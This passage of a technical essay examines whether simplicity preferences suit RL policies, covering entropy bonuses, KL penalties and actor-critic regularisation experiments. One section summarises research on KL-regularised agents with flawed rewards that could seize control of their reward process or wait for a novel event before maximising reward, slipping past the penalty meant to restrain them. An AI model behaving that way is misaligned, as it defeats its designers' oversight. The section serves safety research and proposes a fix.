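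Another of Feng and Zhong's environments has a simple best policy but a complex value function. The agent sees a logic circuit in which the output of every gate is initially unknown. Each action works out one gate, if the agent already knows its inputs, and the reward is 1 once the final gate is known to output 1. The agent can work through the gates in order without knowing the final result in advance. A critic has to predict that result at the start, which means evaluating the whole circuit at once. Feng and Zhong prove that small circuits with a fixed number of layers can compute both the environment's rules and the best policy, while the value function is P-complete, so even many processors working in parallel probably cannot compute it quickly.

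| Environment | Rules | Best policy | Value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formula | easy | hard | hard |
| Logic circuit | easy | easy | hard |

Feng and Zhong suggest that models are generally the easiest to represent, then policies, then value functions. The machine with the film is an exception, and *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that an environment's dynamics can be more complex than its Q-function. In the benchmark environments it examined, large enough networks could represent Q-functions that gave the best known performance. The paper concludes that the size of the weights may be a more informative measure of complexity than the number of units.

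These theorems concern what a network can represent, whereas regularisers are mainly used to keep a network from fitting noise. Still, the theorems complicate the idea that an agent's predictors should be simple while its policy need not be. In the logic circuit environment, a size limit that still allowed the actor to represent a good policy could make it impossible for the critic to estimate values accurately.

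They also bear on an attempt to build a razor for policies out of the actor and critic together. We can read a policy π and a value function V as a partial claim about the environment: an agent that follows π from situation s will do at least as well as V(s). If we scale values so that a constant reward of 1 gives a value of 1, the claim holds when

V(s) ≤ (1 − γ) R(s) + γ × (average of V(s′) under π)

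in every situation. With γ = 0.9, V(s) = 0.5 and R(s) = 0.2, for example, the situations that follow must have an average value of at least 0.53. An agent could then believe pairs (V, π) in proportion to their simplicity, without modelling the rest of the environment. It could describe the machine with the film by the policy "press left" and a constant value, and ignore the screen.

Here the policy's complexity does count against it, because the policy is part of the hypothesis. But the agent prefers a simple pair (V, π) because it is more likely to be true, so the reason still concerns prediction. A complicated V can also make up most of the pair's description, as in the logic circuit environment, so the agent might reject a simple policy because its value is hard to forecast. The pair also does not assign a probability to everything the agent observes, so the agent cannot update its beliefs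 about such pairs by Bayes' theorem in the usual way.

### Planning as inference

Another approach removes the distinction between beliefs and actions. The agent includes its own future actions in its model of the world as unknown quantities, supposes that things will go well, and infers what it must have done. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a plan given success is

P(plan | success) ∝ P(success | plan) × P(plan)

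If P(plan) halves with every extra bit of description, then Occam's razor for beliefs applies to plans too. Suppose the only two plans are a 10-bit plan that succeeds 60% of the time and a 14-bit plan that succeeds 90% of the time. The simple plan starts with 16 times the probability of the complicated one, and it still has 91% of the probability after we condition on success.

An agent that follows this inference will usually choose the plan that fails more often. Evidence can correct such a bias in beliefs about the world, because if a complicated hypothesis is true, each new observation tends to favour it, and it eventually overcomes any fixed disadvantage. But the agent only supposes that a plan succeeds, and does so once. If it conditioned on seven independent successes instead, the complicated plan would come out slightly ahead, since 1.5⁷ is about 17. Nothing in the problem determines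 the right number of successes, so the preference for simple plans looks like an unjustified assumption.

An advantage of the method is that it lets an agent plan with everything it uses to understand the world, including analogies, plans within plans and the example of other people. The prior P(plan) can also come from experience, as when AlphaGo's search started from its predictor of human moves. But these are reasons to start from plans that people use or that have worked before, and a prior learned from experience would favour such plans even if they were complicated.

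### Finding a policy and being predictable

Two practical arguments for simple policies do not depend on beliefs about the environment in this way. The first is that if every good policy is complicated, the agent may have no hope of finding one, so it loses nothing by assuming that a simple one exists. A computer that tests a million programs per second can check every program of up to 40 bits in 25 days, but it would need about 73,000 years to check every program of up to 60 bits.

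This is a good reason to try short programs first when the only method is to list them. Gradient descent does not work through a list, and it regularly finds useful networks with millions of weights, so a penalty on complexity can exclude a better policy that training would have found. The argument also gives no reason to reject a complicated policy that the agent has already found and knows is better. It applies equally to the search for hypotheses, so it is not specific to action.

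The other argument is that simple policies may get higher returns because other agents can predict them. A government can announce in one sentence that it never pays ransoms. If its policy had twenty exceptions, kidnappers would look for borderline cases, and nobody could easily tell whether the government had kept its word. Complicated laws create similar disputes, which benefit people who specialise in exploiting borderline cases. In these examples the return depends on how others understand the policy as well as on what it does, so a short rule and a huge table with the same behaviour can have different returns, contrary to the argument from the thermostat.

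However, the advantage comes from being understood, which a short description does not guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, the best policy against a skilled opponent is to choose each option with probability ⅓. This policy is very simple to describe, but its moves are impossible to predict. A policy with small weights may also be hard to understand for the people or programs that deal with it. And if the agent includes other agents' reactions when it calculates the expected return, it has already counted the benefit of being predictable and needs no separate penalty on complexity.

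In the arguments from simple models, from pairs of policies and values, and from planning as inference, the preference for simplicity comes from prediction. Noisy scores justify a complexity penalty on the policy itself, but only because the agent has to estimate returns from limited data. Predictability is the closest to a reason specific to action, but it applies only where others respond to the policy. None of these arguments establishes a general Occam's razor for policies like the one for beliefs, which follows from the fact that probabilities must sum to one.

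## What entropy bonuses and KL penalties prefer

Weight decay works the same way whether a network's outputs are forecasts or actions, but the usual regularisers for policies act on the action probabilities, not on the size of the weights. A3C, PPO and SAC, three of the best-known algorithms in deep reinforcement learning, use an entropy bonus (optional in PPO). The bonus rewards the policy for keeping its choice of action random, which it can do without being simple.

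Where reinforcement learning does use L2 penalties, the penalised network often has a prediction task. AlphaZero's loss for each position is

(z − v)² − Σ q(a) log p(a) + c‖w‖²

Here z is the result of the game, v is the network's forecast of that result, q(a) is how often the search chose move a, and p(a) is the network's probability for that move. The L2 penalty in the last term therefore regularises a network that is learning to predict both the winner and the moves the search chooses.

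Some agents have no separate policy network to regularise. DQN, the DeepMind algorithm that learnt to play Atari games from the screen, trains a network to predict the return from each action, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest predicted return. An L2 penalty on this network, or on the similar networks in SAC, would regularise a predictor. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) describes QZero, a Go program that also uses a single network of this kind, with entropy regularisation.

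The division is not strict. *Optimization and Regularization Under Arbitrary Objectives* (Lakhani and Pienaar, 2025) describes weight decay as common in reinforcement learning too, with its strength tuned by hand or copied from earlier work. The paper adds that regularisation in this field often has heuristic origins and is not derived from a probabilistic framework.

### What an entropy bonus rewards

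The entropy of a policy in situation s measures how unpredictable its action is:

H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A policy with four actions has an entropy of 2 bits if it chooses uniformly at random and 0 if it always takes the same action. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.36 bits. The entropy bonus adds b × H, averaged over situations, to the return that training maximises. SAC counts future entropy as part of the return, so its critic has to predict how random the policy will be later.

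Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, which earn rewards of 1 and 0. Without an entropy bonus, the best policy always takes the first action. With a bonus of weight b, and entropy computed with natural logarithms, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(reward/b). For b = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, so the agent gives up 0.12 of expected reward to stay unpredictable.

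In return, the agent explores, which gives it a chance to correct an unlucky estimate. If one action has won half its games and another has won one game out of five, an entropy bonus with b = 0.1 makes the agent try the second action about once in 21 episodes. If that action really wins 60% of the time, its record will eventually show this. Lakhani and Pienaar also mention that the bonus discourages the policy from settling on a single action too early.

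An entropy bonus can favour the more complicated of two equally good policies. For example, an agent might face 1,000 situations with four actions each. The first action always earns 1. One of the other three also earns 1, but which one varies between situations without any pattern, and the remaining two earn nothing. "Always take the first action" is a perfect policy with a very short description and an entropy of zero. A policy that divides its choices equally between the two good actions earns the same reward and has an entropy of 1 bit, so the bonus favours it. But describing this policy requires specifying the second good action in every situation, which takes about 1,585 bits.

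### Policy complexity as information

Another measure of a policy's complexity is how much its actions depend on the situation. The mutual information between the situation S and the action A is

I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S)

The first term is the entropy of the action for an observer who does not know the situation. The second, which an entropy bonus rewards, is the average entropy for an observer who does. The mutual information is high when knowing the situation makes the action much easier to guess.

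Four policies for an agent with four equally likely situations and four actions show how the measures differ:

| Policy | H(A\|S) | I(S;A) | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same action | 0 bits | 0 bits | short |
| Uniformly random | 2 bits | 0 bits | short |
| A different action in each situation, by an obvious rule | 0 bits | 2 bits | short |
| A different action in each situation, by an arbitrary table | 0 bits | 2 bits | longer |

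An entropy bonus favours the random policy and gives the other three the same score. A penalty on mutual information counts the constant and random policies as equally simple, because neither uses the situation. It also penalises the obvious rule and the arbitrary table equally, and only description length separates them. With four situations, the table takes less than 5 bits more to specify than the rule, but the gap grows quickly. With 64 situations and 64 actions, the rule and the table both have a mutual information of 6 bits, while a typical table takes about 296 bits to specify.

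Mutual information also gives little weight to rare situations. Suppose a policy takes its default action 99% of the time and follows a rule for choosing among three other actions in the remaining 1%. Its mutual information is at most about 0.1 bits, however long the rule is.

Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with a direct penalty on this measure. Their algorithm, MI-SARSA, subtracts a cost from the reward at every step:

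β × (log π(a|s) − log p(a))

Here p(a) is a running average of how often the agent takes action a across all situations. If the agent moves right 70% of the time, the penalty is 0.36β in a situation where it is certain to move right. The penalty is 3.0β where it is certain to take an action that it takes only 5% of the time overall. The agent therefore departs from its habits only where doing so raises the return by more than it raises the penalty.

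Wu and Sims tested the algorithm in two small grid worlds, a frozen lake with holes and a path along a cliff, with values of β from 0 to 5 and 50 runs for each. In both worlds, policies with lower mutual information earned less. They then moved the hazards every 100 episodes, through 20 layouts. Agents with a strong penalty lost less reward immediately after each change, but they also earned less by the end of each block. The smaller loss is weak evidence that simple policies transfer better, because an agent that earned less before the change also had less reward to lose.

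The penalty in this model represents the limited attention and memory of people and animals. It also determines the model's reaction times, which are longest beside the holes and on the narrow path above the cliff, where the agent must deviate most from its habits. Wu and Sims justify simple policies by the effort they save, without claiming that they earn more reward.

A measure of one action at a time cannot capture patterns across time. A walking robot repeats the same few movements, but an irregular series of those movements could have the same mutual information. In 2023, Saanum, Éltető and colleagues therefore proposed an algorithm that rewards an agent for sequences of actions that compress well. They measured compressibility with either a model that predicts each action from the earlier ones or a standard compression program. The algorithm learned faster and achieved higher returns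 than leading methods on several simulated control tasks. In this case a preference for simple behaviour improved performance, though the benefit may depend on the tasks, since movements such as walking and running are naturally repetitive.

### Staying close to a reference policy

A KL penalty charges the policy for moving its probabilities away from those of a reference policy π₀. It is b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

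KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a))

The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and infinite if π ever takes an action that has zero probability under π₀.

If the reference chooses uniformly among n actions, the KL divergence equals ln n − H(π). ln n is constant, so an entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with this uniform policy as the reference. The penalty on mutual information is also a KL penalty, with the agent's average behaviour as the reference. The choice of reference therefore determines which policies the penalty favours.

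We can work out the best policy exactly. Let r(a) be the reward for action a, and define

π*(a) = π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/b) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this equation for r(a) and substituting the result into the penalised objective gives

Σ π(a) r(a) − b KL(π‖π₀) = b ln Z − b KL(π‖π*)

Only the last term depends on π. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*. π* multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

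Suppose the reference gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the actions have rewards of 0 and 1, and b = 0.5. The unnormalised values are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × e² = 0.74, so the second action gets a probability of 0.45. The penalised objective is then 0.25, compared with 0.10 for staying at the reference and −0.15 for always taking the second action, where the penalty exceeds the extra reward. With b = 0.1, the second action's probability rises to 0.9996.

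The result changes if the reference moves. In trust-region methods, which Lakhani and Pienaar count as another form of regularisation, the reference is the policy before the latest update. If we apply the same penalty three times in the example, each time using the previous result as the reference, the second action's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.45, then 0.86, then 0.98. A moving reference slows the policy's change but does not limit how far it eventually moves. After k rounds with penalty strength b, the policy is the same as after one round with strength b/k. Stopping after a few rounds is therefore equivalent to using a stronger fixed penalty, much as early stopping resembles a stronger L2 penalty.

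AlphaZero's search contains a regulariser of this type, although its designers did not write it down as one. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill, Altché and colleagues, 2020) showed that the rules AlphaZero uses to distribute its search effort approximately solve a regularised optimisation problem. The objective favours moves with high estimated values and penalises divergence from the network's move probabilities, and this penalty shrinks as the search examines more continuations. AlphaZero therefore uses an L2 penalty to regularise its network as a predictor and a divergence penalty to regularise the search that chooses its moves.

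The formula for π* also makes reinforcement learning formally similar to supervised learning. *Supervised learning and reinforcement learning are the same objective* (2026) argues that both minimise a divergence between the model and a target distribution, and differ only in the direction of the divergence and the source of the samples. SFT samples from the example answers and minimises KL(target‖model), which is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer the target allows. Reinforcement learning samples from the model and minimises KL(model‖target), which penalises omissions much less. If the target spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 phrasings of an answer, a model that always uses one of them has a divergence of only 6.9 nats.

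The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* points out that the equivalence is exact only if training includes the KL penalty, which some current recipes leave out. The equivalence also implies nothing about simplicity. In supervised learning the target comes from the data, whereas in reinforcement learning the engineer determines it by choosing the reward, the reference and b.

### The reference as a prior

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' theorem. The reference π₀ corresponds to the prior, exp(r(a)/b) to the likelihood, and the new policy π* to the posterior. In the example, the reward acts as evidence for the second action by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The prior favours the first action by a factor of 9, so the first action remains slightly more probable.

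Planning as inference is a special case. If the reward for a plan is the logarithm of its probability of success, then the formula conditions the reference on one success when b = 1 and on seven when b = 1/7. The number of successes looked arbitrary in that method, and b is just as arbitrary here unless something outside the formula determines it.

The comparison with Bayesian learning fails as data accumulate. In the Bayesian reading of weight decay, each new example adds a term to the likelihood, so the prior's influence fades. Under a KL penalty with a fixed b, more episodes give the agent a better estimate of r(a) but do not change the formula, and the second action's probability is still 0.45 after a million episodes. The penalty therefore does more than correct for scarce data. If the rewards of 0 and 1 are accurate, it leaves the agent with less than half of the reward it could have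 had.

The penalty makes more sense if the reward is suspect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook also known as the RLHF Book, explains that training on human preferences often relies on a reward model, a network that has learned from people's judgements and stands in for the true objective. The reward model is a predictor and makes errors, so a policy that searches for high scores will find answers that the reward model overrates, just as a planner finds plans that its model of the environment overrates. According to the RLHF Book, the reference is most often the model as it stood after training on example answers. The penalty keeps the policy near this reference, so its answers stay similar to those that people have written or selected, and the reward model is more likely to be accurate on such answers.

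*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues that measured this effect. Gao's group trained policies on a simplified reward and scored them with a second reward that they treated as the real one. As the policies diverged further from the base policy, the real reward rose and then fell, roughly following an inverted parabola. When a predictor overfits, its accuracy on new data also rises and then falls. Here too, the policy is restrained because a predictor has made mistakes.

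### Inheriting a predictor's preferences

In a language model, the reference is a network trained by prediction, so a KL penalty can pass the predictor's preferences on to the policy. If two answers earn the same reward, exp(r/b) multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and the ratio between them does not change. Suppose the reference is eight times as likely to write a short proof as a convoluted one, and a checker accepts both. The best policy under the penalty is then also eight times as likely to write the short proof. The penalty thus acts as a regulariser by favouring one of two solutions that fit equally well, in this example the simpler one.

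However, the KL penalty favours outputs that are probable under the reference model, and these need not be simple. Regularisers and built-in biases lead a predictor towards a simple function from texts to probabilities, but a simple function can predict complicated text. A good model of legal contracts gives high probability to long sentences full of exceptions, because lawyers write them, and a policy that stays close to this model will write them too.

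Experiments with the board game Diplomacy show that a policy can also inherit information about how people play from its reference, whether or not that play is simple. In Diplomacy, seven players move armies at the same time, and success depends on anticipating the others. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes a search algorithm that penalises a policy in proportion to its divergence from the reference, a network trained to imitate people. In a version of the game without messages between players, the resulting policies predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation network did and won more against a population of earlier programs.

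A reference policy learned from several tasks can overfit, just as a predictor can. *Minimum Description Length Control* considers agents that learn a general default policy alongside a separate policy for each task. A default that is too simple misses what the tasks have in common, while one that is too complex may overfit to a single task and be of little use on the next. The default is in effect a prediction of what will work in a new task, based on a limited number of old ones. This is a reason to keep the default simple, but it does not apply to the policy for a task the agent already knows well.

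### Simple policies that the penalty barely restrains

A KL penalty adds up over a sequence of actions, so it discourages a long run of unlikely actions much more than a single unlikely choice. A language model that writes 100 tokens of gibberish, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the reference, has a divergence of about 691. Another model might begin with a plan that the reference would choose once in 1,000 times, and then write exactly as the reference would after choosing that plan. Its divergence is only 6.9 for the whole text, even if the plan is bad.

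Cohen and colleagues proved that this gap can be serious when the reference is an ideal predictor. They consider an agent whose reward differs from what its designers want, so near-maximal reward would be a sign of trouble. For example, the agent might get the most reward by taking control of the process that determines it. The designers penalise the agent for diverging from a Bayesian predictor that imitates trusted people. This predictor considers every computable hypothesis about how those people act, and weights each one by Solomonoff's universal prior, which halves with each extra bit in the hypothesis's description.

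The problem arises partly because the divergence is not symmetric. Suppose the trusted people never take some dangerous action, but the imitator's uncertainty leads it to give that action a probability of 1%. The imitator is still good, because KL(people‖imitator) is only 0.01. A policy that matches the imitator, and so takes the action 1% of the time, has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

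The main theorem shows how large this loophole can become. Let E be an event that has never happened before and is easy to describe, such as the first message to arrive in the year 2030. For every hypothesis about the trusted people, there is a rival hypothesis with the same predictions until E, after which the people supposedly start to maximise the agent's reward. The rival's program is longer by at most

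Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(x) + d bits

where U is the agent's reward function, and x is a number that the search for a high-reward policy needs as input. The constant d covers the code for the search. The rival's prior probability is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original. No evidence from before E can separate the two, because they have made identical predictions.

The imitator must therefore keep at least 2^(−Δ) of its belief on the reward-maximising behaviour after E. An agent that waits for E and then maximises reward diverges from the imitator by at most about Δ bits in total, however long it continues. If Δ is 1,000 bits and the agent takes a million actions, the average is at most about 0.001 bits per action. A limit on the agent's lifetime divergence would have to be tighter than Δ to rule this policy out.

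The predictor's own Occam's razor creates the loophole. A policy that searches for the highest reward can be described by a short program, even when its behaviour is intricate. A predictor that favours short programs must therefore give such a policy some probability in a new situation, so the agent incurs only a small KL penalty for following it. The same preference for short programs that favoured the short proof also makes it easy for the agent to pursue a faulty reward.

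More training data hardly helps. As the imitator observes more, the simplest events that have not yet happened become more complex, and Δ increases. But Cohen and colleagues proved that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

The theorem applies to an ideal predictor that no computer can run, and to an agent able to find the high-reward policy. It shows that such a policy exists within a modest divergence of the predictor, but not that training would reach it. Cohen and colleagues therefore experimented with Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. The base model tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty for diverging from it exploited that tendency. They describe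 the result as bad but not catastrophic. They also note that it does not confirm one step of the argument, the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple.

Replacing the KL divergence with another measure of distance may not help. Total variation distance, for example, measures how much probability two policies assign differently. If it is limited to 0.01, an agent could take a disastrous action 1% of the time even if its reference perfectly copied people who never take it. The KL penalty would be infinite in that case. Cohen and colleagues instead propose changing the reference to an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain what the trusted people would do. It then does not have to give probability to behaviour just because it cannot rule that behaviour out. In theory this solves the problem, but the exact method is as intractable as ideal Bayesian imitation,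 and they had no practical approximation to test.

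## Experiments that regularise the policy and value networks separately

Researchers can regularise an agent's actor and critic separately to test whether the agent benefits from penalties on its weights, and not only on its action probabilities. The critic is a predictor, so if weight decay is an Occam's razor for predictions, it should help the critic most. DDPG, an early deep actor-critic algorithm for controlling robots, applies its L2 penalty to the critic. In the most direct comparison, however, regularising the actor helped more.

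### Six regularisers on the policy

Liu and colleagues trained simulated robots on nine tasks. They classed three as easy, such as making a single leg hop forward, and six as hard: one with a four-legged "ant" and five with humanoids. They used four algorithms. A2C (a variant of A3C), TRPO and PPO are on-policy, while SAC is off-policy, meaning it stores its experience in a replay buffer and keeps learning from old episodes.

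They tried an L2 penalty, an L1 penalty, dropout, an entropy bonus, weight clipping and batch normalisation, one at a time. Weight clipping limits every weight to a fixed range, such as −0.2 to 0.2, after each step. Batch normalisation rescales the input to each unit using its mean and spread over the current batch, which adds some noise because batches differ. In the main experiment they regularised only the policy network. They ran each combination with five random seeds and used the average return over the last 100 episodes as the result.

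A regulariser "improved" a case if

(mean return with it) − (standard deviation across seeds) > mean return without it

and the left-hand side also exceeded a minimum for the task. When PPO trained a humanoid to move forward, for example, the mean return was 3,485 without a regulariser, 8,148 with L2 and 3,805 with an entropy bonus. The spreads for the two regularisers were 335 and 349. L2 passes easily, because 8,148 − 335 is 7,813. The entropy bonus narrowly fails with 3,456.

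L2 improved 52.8% of the 36 cases (four algorithms on nine tasks), more than any other regulariser. The entropy bonus and L1 each improved 44.4%, dropout 33.3% (without TRPO, where it does not work), weight clipping 30.6% and batch normalisation 13.9%. L2 led the entropy bonus by only three cases, 19 to 16, and the balance varied with the algorithm:

| Algorithm | Tasks improved by L2 | Tasks improved by an entropy bonus |
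|---|---|---|
| A2C | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| TRPO | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| PPO | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| SAC | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

SAC already rewards entropy, so the bonus in the last row came on top of the built-in one.

When scores are scaled so that the best method in each case gets 100, agents with L2 averaged 90.3, those with the entropy bonus 85.3 and those with no regulariser 71.5. Most of the gain came from the hard tasks, where L2 raised the average from 65.3 to 90.7. Neither L2 nor the entropy bonus ever harmed performance, by a definition of harm that mirrors the one for improvement.

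The test for improvement is lenient, since with five seeds a regulariser with no effect would pass it about one time in ten. Liu and colleagues also tried four strengths of each penalty on each task and kept the best, which gave the regularised agents more chances to pass by luck. When they used a single strength for all tasks with a given algorithm, the share of improved cases fell to 38.9% for L2 and 25.0% for the entropy bonus. Tuning therefore inflated the percentages, but L2 kept its lead. L2 also led by 40% to 26% when they drew other settings, such as the learning rate, at random. On five Atari games, however, the entropy bonus and dropout did somewhat better than L2.

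### Policy, critic or both

On six of the nine tasks, Liu and colleagues also regularised the critic alone and then both networks. (An entropy bonus cannot apply to a critic, which chooses no actions.) These are the percentages of cases that improved:

| Regulariser | Policy only | Critic only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 58.3 | 16.7 | 37.5 |
| L1 | 45.8 | 12.5 | 41.7 |
| Weight clipping | 41.7 | 8.3 | 29.2 |
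| Dropout | 38.9 | 20.8 | 16.7 |
| Batch normalisation | 16.7 | 12.5 | 16.7 |

L2 regularisation helped in 14 of 24 cases when applied to the policy network, 4 when applied to the value network and 9 when applied to both. About four improvements could occur by chance when the strength is chosen from four options. Regularising the value network as well as the policy network seems to have done harm, but the two strengths were tuned separately before being combined and may not have suited each other.

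This reverses the expectation that weight penalties belong on the predictive part of an agent. Critics in general might still benefit from regularisation, because the critics in this experiment either had fairly easy tasks or were not penalised. In A2C, TRPO and PPO, the critic learns from the rewards received over several steps, and the actor uses its predictions mainly to reduce noise. SAC's actor depends much more on its critics, because it is updated towards the actions that two Q-networks rate most highly. In SAC, though, Liu and colleagues penalised only a separate network that estimates v(s), not the Q-networks.

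### Critics that reuse old experience

The Q-networks of an off-policy agent have more opportunity for error because their targets include their own predictions for the next state, and because they train on the same experience many times. The number of repeats depends on the replay ratio, which is the number of training steps per environment step. With a ratio of 16 and batches of 256, the network trains on each recorded step about 4,096 times on average.

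Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, built 64 versions of SAC and trained them on 14 tasks at replay ratios of 2 and 16, with 10 seeds each. Every version combined one method, or none, from each of three groups:

- corrections that make the critic's forecasts more cautious
- general network regularisers: weight decay, layer normalisation (which rescales the activations within a layer) and spectral normalisation (which limits how much a layer can stretch its input)
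- methods for preserving plasticity, the ability of a network to go on learning from new data, such as resets that periodically replace all the weights with fresh random ones

The study tested the network regularisers only on the critic, so it doesn't show whether the actor would have gained more, but it does show that a critic can gain a lot. Layer normalisation was essential for teaching a simulated dog to trot and run from its joint and body readings, tasks that agents without a learned model of the environment had not solved before. Spectral normalisation worked better on tasks with a robot arm. Weight decay did little by itself, but combining it with resets worked better than either method alone.

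Layer and spectral normalisation also reduced the critic's overestimates more than the corrections designed for that purpose. Adding those corrections to agents that already had a network regulariser or resets often lowered the return.

Nauman and colleagues measured overfitting by dividing the critic's error on held-out episodes by its error on the training data. This measure was higher at the higher replay ratio, as expected, but higher values went with lower returns on some tasks and higher returns on others. Low returns were predicted more consistently by overestimation and by the share of dormant units, which barely respond to any input. The critics did overfit, but overfitting was often not what limited the agent. The benefits of normalisation were also less clear when agents learned from images. In a small test with three seeds per task, normalisation lowered the return on two tasks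 and raised it on another.

Weight decay alone did more for DER, an Atari agent descended from DQN. Like DQN, DER has no separate actor, only a network that predicts the return from each action. In *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) trained it on 26 games with five seeds. After 40 million frames, a weight decay of 0.1 gave the best average score, 0.5 the second best, and the usual value of zero the fourth best. On the game Gopher, a weight decay of 0.5 multiplied the return by five.

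This result fits the original expectation better than Liu and colleagues' does, because the regularised network is a predictor. The reason for the result is less clear. A shortage of data is not the obvious explanation, because these runs contained 100 times as much experience as the 400,000-frame runs for which engineers had tuned DER, and at the standard settings DER uses each recorded step about 32 times in either case. The best settings also varied so much between games that an average is a poor guide to any single game.

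### Simple architectures and small actors

Engineers can also favour simple functions through their choice of architecture. *SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) applies this principle to reinforcement learning. Its network rescales each input using the input's running mean and spread. Residual blocks pass the signal through unchanged unless a layer adds a nonlinear correction, and layer normalisation keeps the activations at a steady scale.

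To compare architectures, they drew random weights 100 times, each time computing the output on a grid of 90,000 points and decomposing it into waves. Complexity was the average frequency, with stronger waves counting for more, and the simplicity score was the average of 1/complexity over the draws. For example, a function with equal amounts of frequencies 1 and 9 has a complexity of 5 and a score of 0.2.

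SimBa scored higher than a standard network and two other architectures built for large agents. On three humanoid tasks, SAC with a standard network got worse as the networks grew from 0.1 million to 17 million weights, while SAC with SimBa kept improving. On a set of hard humanoid and dog tasks, where the maximum return is 1,000, switching to SimBa raised SAC's average return by 570.

Lee and colleagues attribute these gains to the bias towards simple functions, and architectures with higher simplicity scores earned higher returns. But they measured simplicity before training and only on two-dimensional inputs, so the score does not show that the trained networks were simple. SimBa's components also make networks easier to train. Residual connections alone added about 50 points to the return and layer normalisation alone about 150, while the complete design added about 550, so much of the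 gain must come from rescaling the inputs or from interactions between the components.

Lee and colleagues varied the sizes of the actor and the critic separately. Making the critic wider or deeper generally raised the return, while making the actor larger tended to lower it. They suggest that the actor may need to represent a simpler function. This agrees with Feng and Zhong's examples of simple policies with complex value functions, and with the poor results of very large policy networks in Lunar Lander.

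However, a much smaller actor does not help. Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025), in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, kept SAC's critics at full size and shrank the actor to 32%, 5% and 1% of its usual number of weights. Returns fell in every environment they tested, and the critics overfitted more as the actor got smaller.

They traced much of the loss to the data that small actors collect. A full-sized actor also did badly when it learned from a small actor's experience. When the smallest actor could learn from a full-sized actor's experience, it generally improved on the tasks where it had lost most. Small actors behaved less randomly, and their critics underestimated returns. SAC makes this underestimation worse by always using the lower of its two critics' estimates, which discourages exploration.

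Mastikhina and colleagues then applied five regularisers to the critics, including weight decay, layer normalisation and resets. Many of these reduced the underestimation, but none raised the return much. Using the mean or the maximum of the two forecasts instead of the minimum worked far better, and on one hopping task it sometimes let a small actor outperform the standard full-sized agent. The critics' overfitting therefore seems to have resulted largely from poor exploration.

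The small actors also ended up with larger weights. Shrinking a network can therefore make it simpler by parameter count but more complex by weight norm, so experiments on actor size cannot replace experiments on weight decay.

### Overfitting

Reduced overfitting is the only common explanation for these gains that is also Occam's reason for regularising. Liu and colleagues argue that it applies even when an agent trains and works in the same environment, because the agent sees only a limited sample of situations and a good policy must generalise to the rest. In support, they show that regularised agents needed less experience to reach a given return and earned high returns more consistently over 100 new episodes. The larger gains on hard tasks also fit this explanation, because those tasks have more situations to cover.

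But an overfitted predictor does well in training and badly elsewhere, whereas the unregularised agents were already doing badly in training. The humanoid's policy network had only two hidden layers of 64 units and learned from 20 million steps, so it had far more data per parameter than a polynomial with as many coefficients as points. It could still have overfitted to recent experience, since PPO makes ten passes over each batch of 2,048 steps before collecting another. We can't tell from total returns whether it did. We would need to compare how much each update seems to improve the policy on its own batch with how much it improves the policy on the next one.

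A result from the same task suggests that overfitting was not the unregularised agent's main obstacle. Liu and colleagues randomly rescaled the robot's observations during training, a form of data augmentation, which is a standard remedy for overfitting. Even with the best of six noise levels, the unregularised agent's return stayed at 3,483, while the L2-regularised agent's return rose from 8,148 to 9,006. If overfitting had been the main obstacle, augmentation should have helped the unregularised agent at least a little.

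Tests on unseen levels are closer to the polynomial example, because an agent can master its training levels and fail on others. Liu and colleagues summarise two such studies from 2018. Farebrother and colleagues tested DQN on altered modes of the Atari games it had learned, and found that L2 and dropout sometimes helped. Cobbe and colleagues found that L2, dropout, batch normalisation and data augmentation all improved performance on new levels of CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, but less than an entropy bonus or occasional random actions did. In 2019 Zhao and colleagues found that algorithms with better results in the training environment could do worse once the environment changed.

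The entropy bonus beat L2 on CoinRun, which tests policies on new levels. If L2 helped policies chiefly by preventing overfitting, its advantage over the entropy bonus should have been largest there. The comparison with the robot tasks is only suggestive, because the robots had continuous controls while CoinRun has a short list of possible actions. The type of task may explain the difference, since the entropy bonus also beat L2 on Atari, where training and test levels were the same.

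### Randomness and easier optimisation

L2 might have helped policies by making them more random. On the humanoid task, the final policy had an entropy of −10.3 without a regulariser, 4.5 with the entropy bonus and 8.1 with L2. (Entropy can be negative for continuous actions.) The humanoid has 17 controls, so these figures mean its actions varied about 2.4 times as much with the bonus, and about three times as much with L2, as they did without a regulariser.

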